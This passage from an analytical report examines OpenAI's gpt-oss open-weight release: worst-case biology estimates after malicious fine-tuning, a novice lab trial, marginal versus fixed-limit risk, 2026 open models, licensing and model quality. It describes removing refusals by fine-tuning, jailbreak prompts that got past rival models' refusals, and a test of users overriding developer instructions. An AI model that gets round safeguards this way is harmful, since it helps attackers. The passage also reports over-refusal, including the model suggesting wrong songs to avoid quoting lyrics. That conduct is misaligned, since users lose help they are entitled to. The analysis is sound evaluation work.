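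A more basic weakness is that filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, and no safeguard the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. gpt-oss can search the web, and better browsing was one of the main sources of its improvement in OpenAI's biology experiment. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so a model that only repeats what it finds adds little. It adds more if it can find obscure facts and explain them to someone who wouldn't have known what to look for.

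Filters may work less well in models trained on biological sequences, such as genomes, than in models trained on ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover harmful abilities in filtered biological models by fine-tuning them. These models do tasks like predicting the effects of mutations, which is quite different from what gpt-oss does, so the finding is only a reason not to assume that any filter works.

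Neither study used gpt-oss, and no outside group appears to have published a replication of OpenAI's experiment on the model. Wallace and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2026. Peer reviewers could assess its reasoning, but they could hardly have reproduced the experiment without the altered weights, the internal training data and the private test questions.

OpenAI later relied on the result when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that classify content according to a written policy. In its *gpt oss safeguard technical report*, the company explained that it had made these models by fine-tuning gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data, and concluded that its earlier worst-case estimate applied to them as well. This is sound if the experiment did find the worst case, because anyone could have made the same models from the weights already available.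 Otherwise, the estimate is wrong for the new models too.

### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a perfect estimate of how high gpt-oss could score would not establish how much it could help a novice, because written tests can mislead in simple ways. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right in the question set from which O'Brien and colleagues built their tests.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly with a randomised laboratory trial. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The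 virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants worked alone, with no protocols and no instruction except in safety and in using language models.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet, but language models were blocked. The models included o3, o4-mini and, later, GPT-5. They ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen for dangerous content. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

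The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and that group finished the task about six days sooner. People with models also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks other than basic pipetting into 22 stages, and a larger share of the group with models succeeded at 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, the researchers estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

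The trial's design happens to fit OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology fairly well. The framework uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and the internet without language models is a reasonable substitute for them. The models available in the trial also included o3, which OpenAI used as its comparison for gpt-oss. The trial therefore gives some support to OpenAI's view that a model can outscore experts on written tests and still be of limited practical help to a novice. If that is true of o3, it is probably true of gpt-oss.

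The statistical support is thin because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In their combined analysis, models might still multiply the success rate on those tasks by as much as 2.35, from under 7% to about 15%. The framework requires "meaningful" help for a model to count as High, and without OpenAI's thresholds it is hard to say whether that increase would be enough.

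The trial also gives reason to doubt that experts know where novices get stuck. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, since people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models succeeded. Assembling DNA and producing virus were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. The models were little help in choosing the DNA fragments and chemicals because they often gave wrong answers. People who used them asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

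OpenAI's biology tests depend on similar expert judgements about which skills are obstacles for an amateur. If troubleshooting protocols is less of an obstacle than biologists think, gpt-oss's low score on ProtocolQA is less reassuring. But if it is a bigger obstacle, a model could do well on the other tests and still be of little use. We can't tell from the trial which is true, because participants could switch freely between models and nobody compared the help they got from a model that is good at ProtocolQA with help from one that isn't.

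Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase they took from Wallace and colleagues. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. More practised users might have benefited more from the same systems, although within the trial the heavier users did no better at growing cells. None of the participants had to set up a laboratory or buy supplies, as a real attacker would. The models were also general-purpose, and neither Hong and colleagues nor OpenAI had novices work in a laboratory with a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology.

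## Should a release be judged against other open models or a fixed limit?

Even if nobody knows exactly how dangerous an altered gpt-oss could be, OpenAI can argue that it would be hardly more dangerous than models people can already download. This marginal-risk argument has three premises:

1. An attacker who can't get gpt-oss can download another open model, whatever OpenAI decides.
2. After similar alterations, the other model would help the attacker about as much as gpt-oss would.
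3. Attackers use whichever available model helps them most.

It follows that releasing gpt-oss adds little to the harm attackers can do.

Nobody can recall published weights, so the other model will certainly remain available. Whether it would help as much is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one skill to another. An attacker could plan with one model and troubleshoot with another, so a release adds something wherever the new model beats the best existing one:

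added capability at a skill = max(0, new model's score − best existing open model's score)

Suppose the best open models score 60 on a planning test and 30 on a troubleshooting test, and a new model scores 58 and 38. The new model adds nothing in planning but eight points in troubleshooting. Its average is only three points higher, which understates how much it could help an attacker who is stuck on troubleshooting.

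The best available model also depends on the attacker's hardware. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB GPU. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which would take up about 531 GB and need seven such GPUs even if all of them were compressed to 4.25 bits each. That difference would matter little to an attacker with a budget in the millions, but a lone amateur's realistic alternative to gpt-oss is a weaker model than Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered only test scores, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and how often they make things up.

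Absolute risk is a model's risk measured against a fixed limit, regardless of what else is available. For OpenAI, that limit is the High capability threshold. In biology, the threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so it doesn't change when a competitor releases something new. A model can therefore exceed the limit without adding to the risk already posed by other open models.

### The biology scores

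OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models, but only for biology. The three models were DeepSeek R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against the other open models |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions | Within the margin of error of all three |
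| TroubleshootingBench | Better than all three by a statistically significant margin |

Someone who wanted tacit knowledge gained little from gpt-oss, because existing open models were already strong in this area. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably to gpt-oss, and that the best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

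On TroubleshootingBench, by contrast, even the original gpt-oss, without the malicious fine-tuning, beat the other open models. That fits poorly with an earlier summary in the same paper, where Wallace and colleagues described their fine-tuned models as "within noise or marginally above" the best open models on biology tests, because a statistically significant lead, even a small one, isn't noise.

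OpenAI based its conclusion on the fact that, on most of the tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Counting tests this way treats them as equally important, but OpenAI didn't do that when it decided whether gpt-oss was High. That decision depended on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the two tests on which gpt-oss fell clearly short of human experts but had some lead over open competitors. If novices are stopped by being unable to find the fault in a failed experiment, then gpt-oss improved most on other open models in the skill that novices most need.

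OpenAI could reply that none of these models troubleshoots well enough to get a novice past the obstacle, so a better score below that level makes no difference. That is a fair reply if a model is no help until it reaches that level. But if each extra correct diagnosis saves a novice some weeks of failure, the lead has some value even below the expert level. We can't tell from the tests which is closer to the truth.

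### Competitors without fine-tuning or a browser

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was uneven in two ways. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse with its best methods but did nothing similar to the other models. It also let gpt-oss search the web, while in its own tests R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking mostly answered without search. However, it used jailbreak prompts to get past the other models' refusals, and on the long-form questions it sampled repeatedly and discarded refusals.

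Both differences favoured gpt-oss and probably exaggerated its lead. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that their results therefore underestimate the competitors' worst case. Where Kimi K2 matched gpt-oss without the extra training and browser that gpt-oss had, an attacker who gave Kimi K2 both might well end up with the better model. Most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and teaching it to use the browser, neither of which is specific to OpenAI's model.

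A little algebra shows what this reasoning needs. Let *G* and *R* be the measured scores of gpt-oss and its best open competitor, and let *g* and *r* be what each would gain if an attacker brought out its full ability. Then:

true gap = (G − R) + (g − r)

If gpt-oss leads a competitor by four points as measured, but a determined attacker could add two more points to gpt-oss and six to the competitor, the true gap is zero. OpenAI had spent a great deal of effort on gpt-oss and hardly any on the other models, so the competitor probably has more room to improve. But gpt-oss has some room too. OpenAI gave it simple tools and no further pre-training, and if it responds unusually well to better tools or more pre-training, the measured lead could be too small.

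OpenAI tried to narrow the difference in browsing by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on R1, as a rough substitute for an open model with a browser. In SecureBio's tests, where R1-0528 could browse, the fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored about three to five points higher, although OpenAI thought R1's browsing set-up made that result less certain. The fairest comparison may be between the released gpt-oss and other open models, all without browsers. Wallace and colleagues found that an open model performed at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests under those conditions.

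OpenAI never measured how dangerous Kimi K2 would be after malicious fine-tuning, which is a reason for worry if releases are judged against a fixed limit. If fine-tuning would have raised its scores as much as it raised those of gpt-oss, the open models of July 2025 were closer to High than their scores suggest. OpenAI could then say with more confidence that gpt-oss added little danger, but only because existing open models were already more dangerous than they had appeared.

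### How the baseline moved

When OpenAI began its comparison, it was mainly considering the open model R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI added them. According to the model card, these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not push the state of the art significantly further.

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was not a significant advance would have been weaker if R1-0528 had been the only comparison. gpt-oss was slightly ahead of it on ProtocolQA, clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, ahead in SecureBio's tests and level on the long-form questions. OpenAI might still have called the advance insignificant, but this became easier to argue after two Chinese companies released models in the last few weeks before gpt-oss came out, which the July delay left time for. Their releases made the difference regardless of any changes OpenAI made to gpt-oss in those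 weeks.

Marginal risk does fall when a competitor releases an equivalent model, because an attacker can use that one instead. But judging releases this way creates an odd incentive to wait. A company whose model is slightly too far ahead can hold it until someone else catches up, and whoever releases first takes on all of the added risk while those who follow take on almost none. gpt-oss itself, including its lead in troubleshooting, became part of the baseline on 5 August, and the next developer could measure a new model against it.

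A broader measure suggests that gpt-oss was not ahead in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, R1-0528 scores 142.2 and the July version of Qwen3 Thinking scores 145.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the order could be wrong. These scores make it less likely that gpt-oss had a large general advantage that OpenAI's biology tests missed, although the index doesn't measure biological risk.

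### Five releases, four points each

Comparing each release only with the last one has a well-known weakness. Imagine that the best open model scores 45 on some test of dangerous ability, that real danger begins at 60, and that developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than five points above the best open model. Five companies then release models in turn, each four points better than the one before:

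45 → 49 → 53 → 57 → 61 → 65

Every company follows the rule, but the fourth release crosses the limit. The total rise is 20 points, which the rule would have forbidden in a single step. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Some of the margins of error in OpenAI's tests were several points wide, so each of the five companies could honestly report that its model was hard to distinguish from its predecessor.

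Wallace and colleagues warned of this danger and said developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. In the example, a company that checks both will stop at 57.

A fixed limit prevents harm only until another company releases a model above it. Suppose a less careful developer publishes a model that scores 61, and a careful one has a model with the same score. Withholding the second model would then prevent very little harm, and people would lose whatever good it would have done. The careful company should release its model under the marginal standard but not under the fixed limit.

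The best argument for holding back is that the two models may not be equivalent. They may score the same and still differ in how cheap they are to run, how easy they are to alter or how good they are at something nobody tested. Also, if careful companies abandon the limit as soon as one careless company crosses it, the careless company in effect sets the limit for the whole industry. But a company that keeps its limit alone puts itself at a real disadvantage for what may be a symbolic gain, and its users may turn to the careless company's model.

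A fixed limit is hard to defend if each developer must be willing to observe it alone. It would be easier to defend if a law or an agreement bound the others too. But the 61-point model is no safer just because a limit is hard to enforce.

### What each standard contributed to OpenAI's decision

gpt-oss met both standards by OpenAI's reckoning, so the release can't reveal which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted. The documents do give some indication. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a High model that published weights can't have, which means that the fixed limit should have been enough to block the release. OpenAI described the comparison with other open models as a further question it "chose to investigate" even if gpt-oss stayed below High. On that account, the comparison could have given the company another reason to hold back but could not have excused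 a model that crossed the limit.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI relied only on the fixed limit and made no comparison with other open models. In biology, its finding that gpt-oss was below High capability rested largely on the model's poor troubleshooting. A reader who isn't convinced by that finding needs the marginal argument, which compares gpt-oss with other open models, much more than OpenAI officially did. Greenblatt, who did not accept that OpenAI had ruled out High capability, relied partly on the marginal argument when he tentatively supported the release.

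But both arguments have the same weak point, because troubleshooting is also where gpt-oss most clearly surpassed other open models. Readers who distrust ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench as measures of what holds a novice back will find the first argument weaker, while those who trust them will find the second weaker.

### The open-weight frontier in late 2026

Sixteen months after gpt-oss came out, open models are far stronger and still a few months behind the best hosted ones.

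The machine learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lagged behind proprietary ones on 3 December, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each leading open model, he identified the first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as well. The strongest open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The top American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

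These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The lags also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Using the same method, Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, so there is no steady trend.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the ECI. Its table gives 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, and 147.3 for o3, the hosted model OpenAI compared gpt-oss with. The ranges overlap, but o3 is probably no longer ahead of the best open models.

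General ability is only a rough guide to danger, and there is better evidence on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best models of February. It was further behind on a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, where it got roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

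AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to bring out their abilities. But its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than a real target. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, similarly concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, but well below the strongest closed American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3, as of October. Epoch used a different measure, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

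It is unclear whether any open model has reached High. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the February models, on AISI's short tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without having established that it met the threshold, and equal scores on short tasks don't make two models equal in a long operation. But GLM-5.3 has since done something close to one part of the definition, the automatic discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Epoch AI reported in October that the model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes showed where the flaws were, so this demonstrates exploitation more than discovery.

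On this evidence, an open model may well have reached or come close to OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, though no OpenAI classification settles the question. Wallace and colleagues' prediction that even small open models might reach High is harder to judge, because most of the leading open models are very large. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the best hosted models within a year. If that still holds, and applies to hacking as well as general ability, small models will match GPT-5.3-Codex by about February 2027.

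OpenAI designated Astra, a hosted model, as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026, so this extrapolation could easily be wrong.

As open models become more capable, new releases can pass the marginal test more easily but have more trouble staying within a fixed limit. A developer could now release a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss and truthfully say that it added little risk beyond GLM-5.3. OpenAI could avoid choosing between the two standards in August 2025, but developers of the most capable open models may now have to choose.

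The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who holds that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", the simplest form of a fixed limit. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that open models also strengthen defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Neither a fixed limit nor a comparison with other open models captures this part of the dispute very well, because both measure how much a model can help attackers and leave the help it gives defenders for a separate judgement.

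### Who else has run the test

OpenAI hoped other developers would use malicious fine-tuning before their own open releases, and at least one has done something similar. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model that handles text, images and audio, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Before the release, the company ran its own safety evaluations, had four independent organisations test the model, and fine-tuned it to study its worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, mentions tests of versions with their refusals suppressed.

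Thinking Machines Lab explained its standard in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that it probably wouldn't. But it considered a finding that the model didn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its adaptability or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had admitted leaving out similar factors.

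Other releases have come with the older kind of evidence, refusal rates. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Mistral said that its model refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, the highest rate of any open model, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Mistral also warned that the protections around its hosted service don't come with the weights. iXBT reported that the model scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and repair software vulnerabilities, so what an altered version could do is a practical concern.

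The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends that developers run worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before every open release. It proposes extending these tests to other ways of changing a model, such as merging it with another or editing its weights directly.

Even if every developer adopted the test, they would still have to decide what to compare the result with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. By the time Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the existing open models included GLM-5.2, so a model could pose a good deal more risk than before and still be found to add no material risk.

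## What developers were given and what they made of it

Whether gpt-oss was worth its risks depends partly on how useful it was to the people who downloaded it. OpenAI released two fast models on very generous terms but said little about how it had made them.

### The Apache licence, section by section

The Apache 2.0 licence dates from 2004, and many developers already knew it from ordinary software such as Android. The text, reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), has nine sections. The first defines terms, and the rest are easiest to follow with an example, such as an insurance company that fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b to sort claims.

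Section 2 is the copyright licence. It lets the company copy the model, alter it and distribute or sell the result anywhere in the world without paying OpenAI. OpenAI can't revoke this permission. *Licence Profile*, a legal journal's commentary on Apache 2.0, notes that this section uses the exclusive rights set out in the US Copyright Act. It describes this wording as much less ambiguous, at least under US law, than that of older licences that simply permit "redistribution and use".

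It is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) takes no position on this in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The insurance company would be safe even if the weights turned out to be free of copyright, because it wouldn't need OpenAI's permission to copy them. OpenAI, however, might then struggle to enforce the licence's conditions.

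Section 3 of the licence covers patents. If OpenAI holds a patent that anyone running gpt-oss would necessarily infringe, a company using gpt-oss may use the patented technique there without paying, but not in an unrelated model. If the company sues anyone, claiming that gpt-oss infringes one of the company's own patents, it loses its patent licence for gpt-oss on the day it files the suit. It keeps the copyright licence, and a lawsuit over an unrelated product has no effect.

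Section 4 sets conditions for passing the model on. If the company distributes its version, it must:

- include a copy of the licence;
- mark the files it has changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices;
- pass on the attributions in the NOTICE file, if there is one.

A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss doesn't have to publish its changes and may put its own terms on them, so it can sell the fine-tuned model as a closed product. If it only runs the model on its own servers, the license's conditions on distributing copies hardly affect it.

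The remaining sections mostly protect OpenAI. Improvements that the company submits to OpenAI come under the same licence unless it states otherwise, and it can use OpenAI's trademarks only to describe where the model came from. OpenAI gives no warranty. If the model wrongly rejects a valid claim, the company generally can't recover its losses from OpenAI unless the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. The company can offer its own customers a warranty, but it must cover any resulting claims against OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't provide technical support for self-hosted copies, according to its help page on the models.

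No section limits what people may use the model for. A hospital and an arms manufacturer get the same terms.

### A usage policy in two sentences

OpenAI added a separate two-sentence *USAGE POLICY*. In the first sentence, OpenAI hopes that people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". The second contains the only requirement, that users "agree to comply with all applicable law."

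The help page describes the Apache licence as "subject to" this policy, but the policy adds very little because it requires users to obey the law, which they have to do anyway. The policy sets out no consequences for violations, and the Apache licence has no clause that ends the copyright permission when someone uses a model illegally. OpenAI invites people to report content that violates its policies, but it can't take the weights away from whoever produced that content.

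The usage policy doesn't seem to have received much attention inside OpenAI. The copy that came with gpt-oss-20b named the wrong model until dkundel-openai and Enes replaced "120b" with "20b" in *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*.

Serendeep points out in *The Open Source AI Lie* that Meta's Llama licence is stricter because it excludes the largest companies and has an acceptable use policy that restricts whole categories of applications. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0 but much shorter and has no explicit patent grant, according to a comparison by dsebastien.

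The gpt-oss licence was a clear improvement on Llama's but only slightly better than those of its Chinese competitors. In *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, Willison (2025) described most of these competitors as already using Apache or MIT licences.

### What OpenAI held back

Along with the weights, OpenAI published the tokenizer, code for running the models, simple versions of the browsing and Python tools, and guides to fine-tuning. It did not release the training data, the training code or the base models.

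The Open Source AI Definition has three requirements for the materials a developer must share:

| Requirement | What the definition asks for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The weights, on approved terms | The weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| Code | All the code used to process the data and to train and run the model | Code for running the model |
| Data information | A complete description of the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it | A few sentences |

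gpt-oss passes on parameters and fails on the rest. OpenAI described the data for the first phase of training in three sentences of the model card. They give the rough amount, the main subjects, the filters used and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. It covered the data for the later phase in one sentence, as "a wide range of problems" in programming, mathematics, science and other subjects.

The definition lets developers keep some data private. A developer can withhold medical records, for example, if it describes them in enough detail for a hospital to build a similar dataset. OpenAI could therefore have met the definition without releasing its whole collection, but it would have had to list its public and purchased sources. Lambert noted that American companies face many open copyright lawsuits and can't take back a model once they release it. A full list of sources would probably help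 the people suing them, but OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason for not publishing one.

Calling gpt-oss "open-source weights" instead of an open-source model wouldn't help, because the Open Source Initiative applies the same requirements to weights. The organization doesn't certify individual models, but its volunteers tested the definition on existing ones while it was being drafted. OLMo and Pythia, two model families that non-profit groups built for research, passed. Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-2 were among those that failed.

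Willison nevertheless called the Apache licence a "proper" open source licence, and in a later digest he described the models as "genuinely open source" because of it. He is right about the licence. It defines source as "the preferred form for making modifications", nearly the same phrase OSI uses, but it also covers works that a company publishes only in finished form. OpenAI could therefore apply it to the finished weights without sharing anything it used to produce them. On its help page, OpenAI answers the question of whether the models are open source by saying it calls them "open models" or "open-weight".

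The missing materials matter little to the insurance company. OSI itself acknowledges that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original training data. The materials matter much more to anyone who wants to know why gpt-oss behaves as it does, which is the question behind several of the complaints about the models.

Two early worries about the release were wrong. The model card describes how the models route tokens to experts, although Goldman reported that OpenAI had not described this. The paper OpenAI published showed how effectively fine-tuning could remove refusals, whereas Lambert had believed on release day that OpenAI was about to publish methods for making them hard to train away.

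### Fast, cheap and small enough for a laptop

Willison, a programmer who writes a popular blog about language models, tried both models on the day they came out. He ran gpt-oss-20b on his Mac, where it used just under 12 GB of memory, and asked it to write code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual informal test. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned for 0.07 seconds and produced code with an error that he had to fix by hand. It reasoned for about four seconds at medium and nearly six minutes at high, with much of that longer time spent reconsidering where the seat should go. Willison doubted that any such picture was worth the wait.

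The model also wrote a working version of Space Invaders after eleven seconds of reasoning. GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese open model, had written a version that impressed Willison more, but that model needed 47 GB. He later called gpt-oss-20b his new favourite local model and said it was good enough for useful work related to programming. The larger model wouldn't fit on his laptop, so he used it through hosting companies. One of them, Cerebras, ran it at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens per second.

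At first he thought OpenAI probably now had the best open-weight models available, but he had to add an update once the independent results came in.

Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) found that hosts charged a median of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b. That was about a seventh of OpenAI's input price for o4-mini ($1.10) and a sixth of its output price ($4.40), and roughly a twelfth of the price of o3.

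Mowshowitz collected many comments from other early users, who disagreed sharply. A programmer called Taelin found gpt-oss-120b "definitely smarter" than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3 on his own tests, though still unable to do his job. Flavio Adamo was impressed that the smaller model could program a ball bouncing inside a rotating hexagon, and thought it beat models two or three times its size. Riccardo Spagni called gpt-oss "atrociously bad" next to Kimi and Qwen. Joel asked one of the gpt-oss models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to make a very simple web page. Gemini got it right the first time, while the gpt-oss code had bugs, but he still found it incredible that the gpt-oss model ran decently on his laptop.

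These are mostly impressions from a handful of prompts, and people didn't always say which model or settings they had used. They suggest that gpt-oss was better at short, self-contained problems than at longer jobs. Willison had the same reservation about every model he had run on his own machine. He wrote that they could manage a single simple tool call, but not the dozens or hundreds that a hosted coding assistant makes in one session.

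By OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss-120b was good at using tools, completing 67.8% of the retail tasks in Tau-Bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent. *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* gives 63.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 65.6% for o3. The model did much worse on an independent test of longer work. It was tested for Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to reproduce published research results from the original code. *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* reports a success rate of 11.1% with one agent program and 8.9% with another. That would be five and four successes out of 45, so the difference between the two programs means little.

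### Thin knowledge and confident errors

Many users complained that gpt-oss knew very little about the world and made things up. OpenAI's own tests support these complaints. OpenAI tested the models without web search on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people. The model card reports how often each model was right and wrong, but doesn't list the remainder, which is the share of questions the model didn't answer.

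| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| **PersonQA** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer to more than three-quarters of the questions and declined only one in twenty. Declining far more often would have served users better. But OpenAI's hosted o4-mini declined even less often, so on this test the larger gpt-oss model was no more prone to guessing and just had less factual knowledge. It compared less well on PersonQA, where it declined less often than o4-mini and was wrong considerably more often.

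OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that its earlier models tended to get wrong, so most users will see error rates below these percentages in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI attributes the errors to smaller models having less room for facts, and says a search tool reduces them. Size is clearly part of the explanation, since gpt-oss-20b did much worse than gpt-oss-120b, but it may not be all of it. A Hugging Face commenter called phil111, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that two other models of about the same size, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, scored between 10 and 12 on SimpleQA, compared with 6.7 for gpt-oss-20b. He described this as about an order of magnitude less broad knowledge. Those scores differ by less than a factor of two, but he also argued that nearly all of gpt-oss's correct answers came from academic subjects, which would mean it knows less about everything else than its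 score suggests.

Search helps only if the model realises that it needs to look something up. Another user, Teortaxes, raised this problem. The worry seems justified, since the model left few SimpleQA questions unanswered, which suggests that it rarely notices when it doesn't know something. OpenAI didn't publish scores on the two tests with browsing turned on, so it is hard to tell how much search helps in practice.

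### Too many refusals?

Some users also found the models too cautious. Sherveen Mashayekhi typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" but couldn't get gpt-oss-120b to recognise them. It suggested a series of wrong songs instead, apparently to avoid reproducing the right one. Another user reported that it refused to imitate a "specific named brain scan". Mowshowitz thought some of this caution was to be expected, because users have more ways to attack an open model's safeguards, so it needs stricter ones by default.

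The model card doesn't show how common these refusals were. Its safety tests measure how often a model avoids producing unsafe content, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. OpenAI reported no test of how often gpt-oss refuses harmless requests.

gpt-oss-120b was usually somewhat stricter than o4-mini in OpenAI's safety tests. In a set of difficult conversations, it avoided unsafe answers about harassment or threats 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for o4-mini. It was slightly more permissive on violent crime, at 81.7% compared with 84.5%. A stricter model will probably refuse more harmless requests too, so the complaints are plausible, but the evidence for them is anecdotal.

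Developers also had a more practical safety problem, which drew fewer complaints. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss can give it standing instructions, such as never to reveal a password, and users may try to override them. In one of OpenAI's tests of such conflicts, the user tried to make the model say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition. gpt-oss-120b resisted 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that developers might therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks with standing instructions, and suggested that they fine-tune the models to resist any attacks they encounter.

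### Trained for the tests?

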